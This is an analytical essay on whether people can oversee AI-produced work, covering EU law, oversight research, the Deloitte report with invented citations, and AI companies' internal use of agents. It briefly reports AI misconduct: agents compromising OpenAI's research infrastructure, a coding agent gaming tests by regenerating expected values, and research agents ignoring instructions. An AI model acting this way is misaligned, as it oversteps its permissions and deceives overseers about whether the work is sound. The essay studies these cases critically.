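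According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. Taken literally, this excuses the analyst because he lacked the knowledge. That seems too generous. Tracing handles such cases better, because it bases responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. The analyst's ignorance goes back to when he typed the director's question without asking what it was for. Whether that was his fault depends on what the city had told him to do. If his instructions were only to check AI output for errors, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever wrote them.

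An overseer's success also depends on what the oversight is for. Sterz and colleagues concentrate on reducing risk, though they allow for other aims. Someone whose job is to prevent harm might reasonably approve the housing review because it contains nothing dangerous, even though it would do harm later if the director relied on it or spent Thursday reading it.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that may help or hinder an overseer, and some can do both. Having to answer for a decision may make people more attentive, but someone who must file a report each time she overrides the system may let a wrong output stand. Their scheme is a proposal based on existing research, and they leave open how effective an overseer has to be in a given setting.

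An organisation that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control. Those people may not feel responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and had done less to cause the crash, than those who had one. The experiment was about people's sense of their own responsibility, so it does not show whether they would have caught errors or understood anyone's needs.

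### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises the list. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

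- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

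Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, claims that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough, but it gives no figures for how many do so.

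The AI Act's provision on automation bias requires providers only to make awareness of the bias possible, and people who are aware of it can still show it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. For example, a city can buy a system with excellent warnings and then give its staff forty reviews a day to approve. It is also unclear how an inspector would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they sufficiently understand a system's limits.

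These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, reports that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

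Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

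Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 say an organisation cannot escape the article by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, summarises the requirements similarly and calls review by someone who has lost the necessary knowledge "compliance theatre". The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office adds that reviewers should not apply recommendations as a matter of routine and should consider factors beyond the system's input data.

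In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee signs the loan refusal.

The article still gives organisations a reason to involve a person, even if only slightly. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that most uses of AI probably don't count as solely automated, so the people affected lose the article's protections and may learn little about what the human did. They keep their general rights under the GDPR, including access to their own data. The paper's title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to advertising a human in the loop to make a system look safe.

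### The question as well as the output

Neither law would have applied to the housing review. The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose and how people use them, and its high-risk list does not include summarising research for a contract decision. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, whereas the director was deciding whether to keep a supplier. If the city had used AI to decide which people sleeping rough should get housing first, both laws might well have applied.

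Even then, they would mainly have covered review of the output. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14's list of what overseers must be able to do doesn't mention the system's input, which overseers may need to understand just as much. In the housing case, the mistake was in the input, which was the analyst's request. Under Article 14, an overseer could disregard an output because it answers the wrong question, but nothing in the article helps her find out that it does.

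Other provisions come somewhat closer. Article 26 requires organisations that control the input data to make sure it is relevant to the system's intended purpose. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms to assess, before they first use certain high-risk systems, whom the systems will affect and what harm they might do. This could prompt a city to ask whose interests its housing software should serve. But the assessment covers the planned use of the system, so an analyst could not learn from it why a director has made a particular request.

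The regulators' test under the GDPR demands more of the individual reviewer. A reviewer who must look beyond the input data may discover that an applicant's income was low because of a temporary illness. But the reviewer is still answering a question the bank has already set, which is whether to grant this loan.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that much research on oversight assumes somebody has already settled what the decision is about, though AI systems can help to settle it. An agency that uses a score, for example, may come to treat need as a predicted cost, or merit as a number. Ji also objects that studies of oversight concentrate on the professional who uses the system and neglect whether the person affected can question how the decision was set up. Ji is mainly concerned with large choices in people's own lives and offers an argument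 rather than measurements.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise officials' discretion, and some require oversight to be meaningful. Green objects that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people often miss a system's errors and override it when it is right. Training and explanations have not reliably fixed this.

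He then argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

Green would replace this reliance on individual officials with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. Under such a rule, the housing department would have to show that its analysts can tell when an AI-written review fails to serve the director.

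Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that critics should not dismiss human oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. People sometimes catch a machine's errors, and researchers have found designs that help. In one design, the system offers a set of answers that has a known probability of containing the right one, and a person chooses only when the set has more than one answer. On some tasks, people are more accurate when they choose from such a set than when they decide without it.

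Gaube and colleagues answer Green differently, by spreading oversight across an organisation. In their framework, people check individual outputs in real time, developers watch for patterns over many cases and redesign the system or the task, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Someone who looked at fifty of the analyst's reviews together might notice that directors rarely used them, which one review alone would not reveal. The framework is a plan for oversight and does not show that organisations which follow it avoid harm.

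These replies do not refute most of Green's argument. He can accept that oversight works under the right conditions and still insist that an agency show those conditions hold before relying on it. His alternative has its own weakness, because the public and its representatives can also approve a system without understanding it. But it has an advantage for judging needs, because people can ask in a public review whether a prediction is the right thing to want, while an official who receives a score for every case has little occasion to ask. Public review suits a system with one fixed use better than an AI tool that may write about outreach and parking fees on the same day.

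### How people use scores and profiles

Green's doubts drew partly on experiments he had run with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 people recruited online to read short descriptions of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who saw an algorithm's estimate were still less accurate than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. They also responded to the algorithm's estimate differently depending on the defendant's race, in ways that raised their own estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

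Their later study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), comes closer to examining judgment of need. Its 2,140 participants made decisions as well as predictions, which allowed Green and Chen to study how much weight people gave to risk. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial. Seeing a risk score made them more sensitive to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. Others decided on government loans for home improvements. The score made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent.

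In both settings, the shift worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions. Judges and loan officers have several aims, such as protecting liberty or helping people, but a score provides information about only one of them. The participants seem to have let the score influence which aims they based their decisions on. However, they were members of the public playing a role, and trained officials handling real cases might behave differently.

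*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices.

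In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, some of them may have lacked fitting intentions as well as knowledge. They may instead have understood what their employers wanted. The experiment measured whether oversight prevented discrimination, the standard the researchers had chosen, but the interviews suggest that participants were applying a different one.

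In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. People in the third profile, whom the system placed furthest from employment, could get very little. The clerk who conducted the interview could change the profile, but research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that clerks did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

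A low rate of changes does not by itself show that oversight failed. If the profiles were nearly always right, good clerks would seldom change them, and the figures don't show how many were wrong. The reasons for the low rate are more worrying. They included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. A clerk who believes a change will get her into trouble has less causal power than the rules suggest. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because it should have been based on a statute, not a ministerial regulation, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

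Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did correct a system. They take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, that estimates the family's long-term risk. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

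The tool had changed the workers' decisions, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had information that the tool did not use, including what the caller had told them, and they could look up the family's history. A worker who read the records and saw little cause for concern had grounds to doubt a high score. The study does not show that workers recognised particular scores as faulty, and a recalculated score is only an estimate of the risk to a child.

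*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. Under the workers' actual decisions, they differed by 9 points. In interviews, the workers said they considered each family's circumstances as a whole and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm got wrong.

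They also objected to what the tool predicted. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed workers in the county. The score predicts events over the next two years, such as whether a court will remove the child from home, whereas the workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now. They knew of this mismatch and took it into account when deciding how much to rely on the score. This is rare evidence that people who use an AI system at work can notice that it predicts something other than what they need to know.

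Allegheny's workers were well placed to notice errors in the score. They made the decision themselves, so they knew what it required, and they got the caller's account before the score. The housing analyst had neither advantage. The workers also dealt with the same kind of decision every day, which gave them many chances to learn where the score went wrong, while the analyst might see one contract renewal a year. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so they may not explain the difference. First-hand contact alone does not seem to be enough, because the Polish clerks also met people face to face but hardly ever changed a profile.

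### A government report with invented references

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. The review examined a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, including whether its rules matched the law. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and the book did not exist. He found other errors, including references to nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

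Deloitte reviewed the report, and the department published a corrected version in October, as the Associated Press and other outlets reported. The new version disclosed that the work had involved a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a method.

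At least two organisations could have caught these errors before publication, and both had a person who could have refused to release the report. Rudge found the errors without access to either organisation. He knew the field well enough to be suspicious, and could then check the references in a library catalogue or court records. Someone with no legal training could have found the same errors by looking up every reference, though it would have taken longer.

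The dispute between Rudge and the department is harder to settle. Correcting the references might be enough if the recommendations came from sound work on the computer system and the references were added later, but not if the AI tool supplied part of the reasoning. Readers of the published report cannot easily tell which happened.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the review met the department's need. Suppose officials had to decide that month whether to suspend the penalties, but the report only helped them plan next year's software. If every reference was genuine, outsiders would have no reason to complain. The officials might not complain either, since they had approved the work and might not want to admit they had asked for the wrong thing. Public scandals come mostly from failures that outsiders can prove, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure occurs.

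If an agency publishes the terms of a review, outsiders can check whether the report covers them. A jobseeker who has lost a payment may also object that the review should have asked whether penalties help people find work. That objection may be right, but it concerns whose interests the review should have served. To show that Deloitte had misread what the department needed, a critic would have to know what the department's officials were trying to decide and when.

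## What does practice inside AI companies show?

At AI companies, the person who delegates work to an AI system often needs the result herself. An engineer who asks for a change to a program usually knows what the change is for, whereas the housing analyst did not know why the director wanted a review. These companies also delegate an unusually large share of their work to AI, so their staff are an early example of people directing work they no longer do themselves. Most of the evidence is self-reported by companies that sell the systems they describe.

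### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude, and the figure may be too low because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. But a line count doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

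The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate was also somewhat too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought that a staff survey on model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately.

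OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated research intern, by its own measurements. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. In the summer of 2026, they paused one form of training on OpenAI's latest models for two weeks after OpenAI's agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

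OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the company's account of who decides, but OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while carrying out a project can take thousands of lines, so agents could influence many decisions even if planning is a tiny part of their output.

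An automated classifier also judged whether the agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks it judged successful that would take a person four to eight hours. So people were still directing the agents, but this measure doesn't distinguish between correcting a mistake, supplying something they had left out, and changing their minds.

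Anthropic used Claude to judge sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The housing review would probably have passed a test like this, because the analyst asked for the evidence, received it and corrected nothing.

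### What engineers delegate and what they keep

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a light check. The answers were also coarse. The lowest option for the year ahead in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was 0 to 20 per cent, so someone who expected to delegate nothing would have chosen the same answer as someone who expected to delegate a fifth.

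People tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or boring. They kept strategic work for themselves, along with design decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation. One engineer explained that Claude started without much of what the engineer knew about the team's code, and that doing the work was quicker than finding the right prompt. In the terms used for the housing case, the engineer had knowledge of the situation because the work was their own.

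The boundary was already moving in 2025, as the transcripts show.

| Claude Code use at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that involved designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Transcripts that involved building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |

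These figures are shares of use, so they could reflect teams adopting the tool for different jobs. They still suggest that engineers kept design work partly because earlier models did it badly, and that engineers may hand over more of it as models improve.

Some engineers used the time they saved to work more closely with the people their work was for. One said that a cycle of building, scheduling meetings and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could become a working session of a couple of hours, with immediate feedback from colleagues. Software engineers would call this validation. Respondents also estimated that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. That work included some tools that were merely nice to have, and the survey did not cover whether anyone needed them.

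The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The models respondents used are also well over a year old.

### Supervising work they practise less

Several interviewees described Bainbridge's problem in their own jobs. Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision. One person worried less about being unable to write code than about becoming unable to use AI safely.

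Another explained that engineers used to pick up an understanding of how a system works while tracking down difficult faults by hand, because they read a lot of documentation and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the fault. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer sees much less of the system. Bainbridge's operators needed a similar understanding of their plant.

One senior engineer mainly used AI when they already knew what a good answer looked like, which they had learned by writing software "the hard way". They thought a junior engineer would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem only someone with experience would have recognised.

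Other engineers were not worried. One accepted losing skills that were no longer needed and expected to be able to regain them if necessary. Another had learned faster in some areas because ideas were quicker to test. Some occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice.

By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose which remarks to publish and didn't test anyone's skills. Engineers may not notice which skills they have lost. The experiments on skill formation gave mixed results.

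Staff also ask each other for help less often. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less, but said they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said their collaboration with colleagues had not changed. At OpenAI, posts declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers. A junior engineer who asks a colleague how to get a script running may also hear why the team needs it. Neither company measured whether its staff now know less about what their colleagues need.

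### Why two research projects failed

The companies' figures mostly concern tasks that staff had set and could assess along the way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left agents to work on open research questions for six days. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

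One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

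The agents then tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detector project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector could do better by using the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though he added that in his own experience the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent was therefore probably right to reject those signals but wrong to conclude that no others could work.

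The agents had AI reviewers that raised many of the objections the human experts later made, so noticing faults was not the main difficulty. The agents gave the most damaging objections similar weight to the many minor ones. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have changed the experiment or started again.

So the papers failed mainly because the agents misjudged what would answer the question. Both papers were also too long for the conference and hard to read. The agents ignored instructions about how long to explore and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

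The two reviews show different ways of missing what the researchers wanted. In the detector's case, the agent failed to meet a need written in its instructions, which said that the contribution should depend on something distinctive about this kind of model. The detector it finally proposed didn't depend on anything distinctive, and Nguyen thought it largely repeated earlier work.

In the personality project, the reviewer David Africa said in a side comment that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. Part of the point was to create a space of traits that researchers could search when training future models. The instructions asked for a method of changing traits, evidence on whether the traits could be combined, and a test of their effect on other behaviour, but did not mention this use. Even a researcher who had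 spent months on the question had left part of the project's purpose out of the request. The omission may have been deliberate, since the authors had agreed not to hint at promising approaches. Africa's other criticisms do not depend on it.

Two projects cannot show how often agents fail like this. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no good answer, which may have led them to claim a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Seven of the 12 collaborators they surveyed beforehand had predicted that any failure would come mainly from poor creativity or judgment, so the team's expectations may have influenced its conclusion. The co-authors still disagree about whether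 to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an early belief. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had many of the same problems, but newer models have come out since.

Agents have done much better when people defined success for them. Anthropic asked Claude agents to work out how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety, and scored them on how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

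Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment during investigations. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from one of the models, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who could not tell which situation she was in would not know when to take the model's advice.

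### More work than people can review

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. If engineers merged eight times as much code and spent the same total time reviewing it, each line would get an eighth of the review time. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. The estimate covers only errors in the code, not changes that worked but that nobody needed. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study that followed a company's mandate to double output, describes the same bottleneck.

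Outsiders can examine this through public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed proposed changes in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was lower by a median of about eight percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

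*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined changes to open-source projects that a person and an AI had made together, and found that about two thirds came from people who did not own the code. Projects approved these people's changes faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though an outsider probably knows less about what a project needs. The changes may have been simpler, but the study does not establish why they got less scrutiny.

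Both studies measured whether people reviewed the work and how closely, but not whether they caught errors or judged what the project needed. The AI companies' private code may also get more careful review than their public code.

### Choosing goals without doing the work

People at these companies may be moving up to work where their judgment matters most. Anthropic says its new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. If Claude does the specified tasks, more people can spend their time choosing problems. The failed research projects support this view, because the agents could do the engineering but still needed someone to judge what would count as an answer.

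But senior staff presumably learned to choose problems partly by doing junior work first. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, and Nguyen could say which signals don't work because he had worked in the field. If people learn which goals are worthwhile by doing the work, a company whose staff stop doing it may gradually lose that skill.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer spends four hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to build and 36 hours building it. If Claude does all the building and she never has to check it, she can make ten such decisions a week with the same care. She gets much more practice at choosing, but she loses the 36 hours of building in which she might have discovered that a feature was harder than it looked or that a colleague's request made no sense. Whether her choices improve depends on how much she learns from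 choosing compared with building, and on whether she finds out how the ten projects turned out.

The evidence from these companies can't settle which view is right. On either view, today's senior staff should choose goals well, because they learned their jobs before AI did so much of the work. The same was true of the former manual operators in the first automated plants that Bainbridge described. The two views differ on people who never do the work, and the companies' reports contain no comparison of how well those people choose goals. The models are also improving quickly, which could hide a decline in people's judgment behind better output. And the companies measure lines of code, successful sessions and estimated productivity, none of which shows whether a goal was worth pursuing.

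Anthropic argues that AI would continue to speed up AI development even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, because most progress is incremental work. If so, people's choices would matter more. Anthropic expects each person to direct far more work than before, so one badly chosen goal could waste much more work.

The engineers have several advantages over the housing analyst. They can read code, they know how their tools tend to fail, and they can often find out within minutes whether a program runs. But they also delegate work outside their expertise. One told Anthropic that they did not know Git or Linux, two common software tools, very well and relied on Claude for problems with them. Another often asked Claude to be the expert and suggest what to consider. Anthropic's non-technical employees also use Claude Code, most often to fix faults. All these employees lack some knowledge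 of the subject, as the analyst did, but they usually know what they want the result for.

An engineer's position is most like the analyst's when she approves a change that another team requested. She can confirm that the code does what the request described, and she may be far better at this than the analyst was at judging studies. But she still has to ask the team to find out whether the change will solve their problem.

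## Which measures preserve judgment, and how can an organisation test them?

Asking what a piece of work is for helps most before the work starts, whether an engineer is asking another team or an analyst is asking a director. An organisation can also take measures while the AI works, when someone reviews the result, after the decision, and over the years in which staff keep or lose their skills. Several of these measures are supported by argument alone, and most experiments on the others tested whether people catch errors. An organisation that adopts them should therefore test them on its own work.

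### A brief before the work starts

If the housing analyst had talked to the director for ten minutes before he typed anything, he could have written a decision brief, a short note on what she was deciding and what would help her decide. This example is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the present street outreach contractor for another year |
| Decision-maker | The housing director, who must explain her choice to the council |
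| Deadline | Friday at noon, with a half-page outline on Wednesday |
| Options | Renew for a year; extend for three months and look for another provider; let the contract end |
| Findings that would change the choice | Against renewal: fewer than half of the people housed last year still have a home. For renewal: the contractor missed its targets because the night shelter was full. Against a short extension: no other provider could start within three months. |
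| People affected | People sleeping rough, outreach workers, residents; ask two outreach workers what current clients would lose |
| Leave out | Whether street outreach works in general |

With this brief, the analyst would ask the AI system to compare the contractor's placement records with its targets and list the recorded reason for each missed target, instead of asking for the evidence on outreach. He would also see that some of the answers are not in any document, and that he has to ring the outreach workers and the other providers himself.

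The most valuable entry is the list of findings that would change the choice, because a report that could not produce any of them is no use for this decision. It is also the hardest entry to write, since the director may not have worked out what those findings are. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, an argument about software built by AI agents, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that people can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the general rule behind it. The analyst can therefore make up a few findings and ask the director what she would decide in each case. If she would renew the contract whatever the studies of other cities found, he needn't look for those studies.

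The case for the brief relies on reasoning and some indirect evidence. Wen and colleagues' agents met the need better when the question was complete, and prompts helped people list more of their objectives, but neither line of research tested a brief.

A brief takes perhaps twenty minutes of two people's time, which is too much for a request that the AI can answer in one minute. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the effort put into assurance should grow with the risk. An organisation could apply the same rule by requiring briefs only for work that informs a spending decision or affects people outside the office.

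Briefs can also fail because people trust them. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a data storage program. The agent made it about six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values on demand instead of storing them, and the result passed every test. Nobody had written down that a storage program must store what people give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to either. Every brief will omit something that seemed too obvious to mention. A brief can also go out of date, for example if the contractor loses its manager on Thursday. And an analyst who fills in the form without talking to the director has recorded only his own guesses, which the form makes look like hers.

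The invented brief doesn't include which way the director is leaning. The analyst should know her leaning, but he might keep it out of his request to the AI. Experiments on sycophancy have produced conflicting results on whether a system that knows what a person favours will mislead her, and leaving this information out has almost no downside.

### Assumptions and questions during the work

Before the AI starts to search, the analyst can instruct it to list its assumptions about the decision, the reader and the options, and wait for his reply. He can correct a wrong assumption in a minute then, whereas after the report is finished he may have to start again. But Li and colleagues found that agents often ask about the wrong things, and the list may leave out the assumption that matters. The analyst also has to read the list with some care.

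Researchers have tried to secure that care with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in an interface that make people think before they can go on, such as a checklist or a timer that prevents quick answers. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested some of these steps on 200 online workers who received suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were deliberately wrong, people did better with the steps than with explanations of the AI's reasoning. But they disliked the steps, and those who already tended to enjoy thinking hard benefited most. The experiment measured whether people caught errors, and it came before chatbots that write long reports.

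Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on tasks closer to the analyst's work. They recruited 214 people online to review AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps), which the draft repeated. People rated whether the work was ready, completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether people identified the fault in their feedback, or correctly found none.

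One group chose a part of the plan and said what the AI had assumed. Another chose the most critical part and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked to proceed. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but none of the three groups differed significantly from the control group. The paper concludes that the assumptions step was the most effective, but the results support this only in comparison with the what-if step.

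An appendix casts doubt even on that. It gives each group's accuracy after adjusting for differences between people and between tasks.

| Forcing step | People | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 52% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| What-if | 50 | 58% |
| Both | 59 | 42% |

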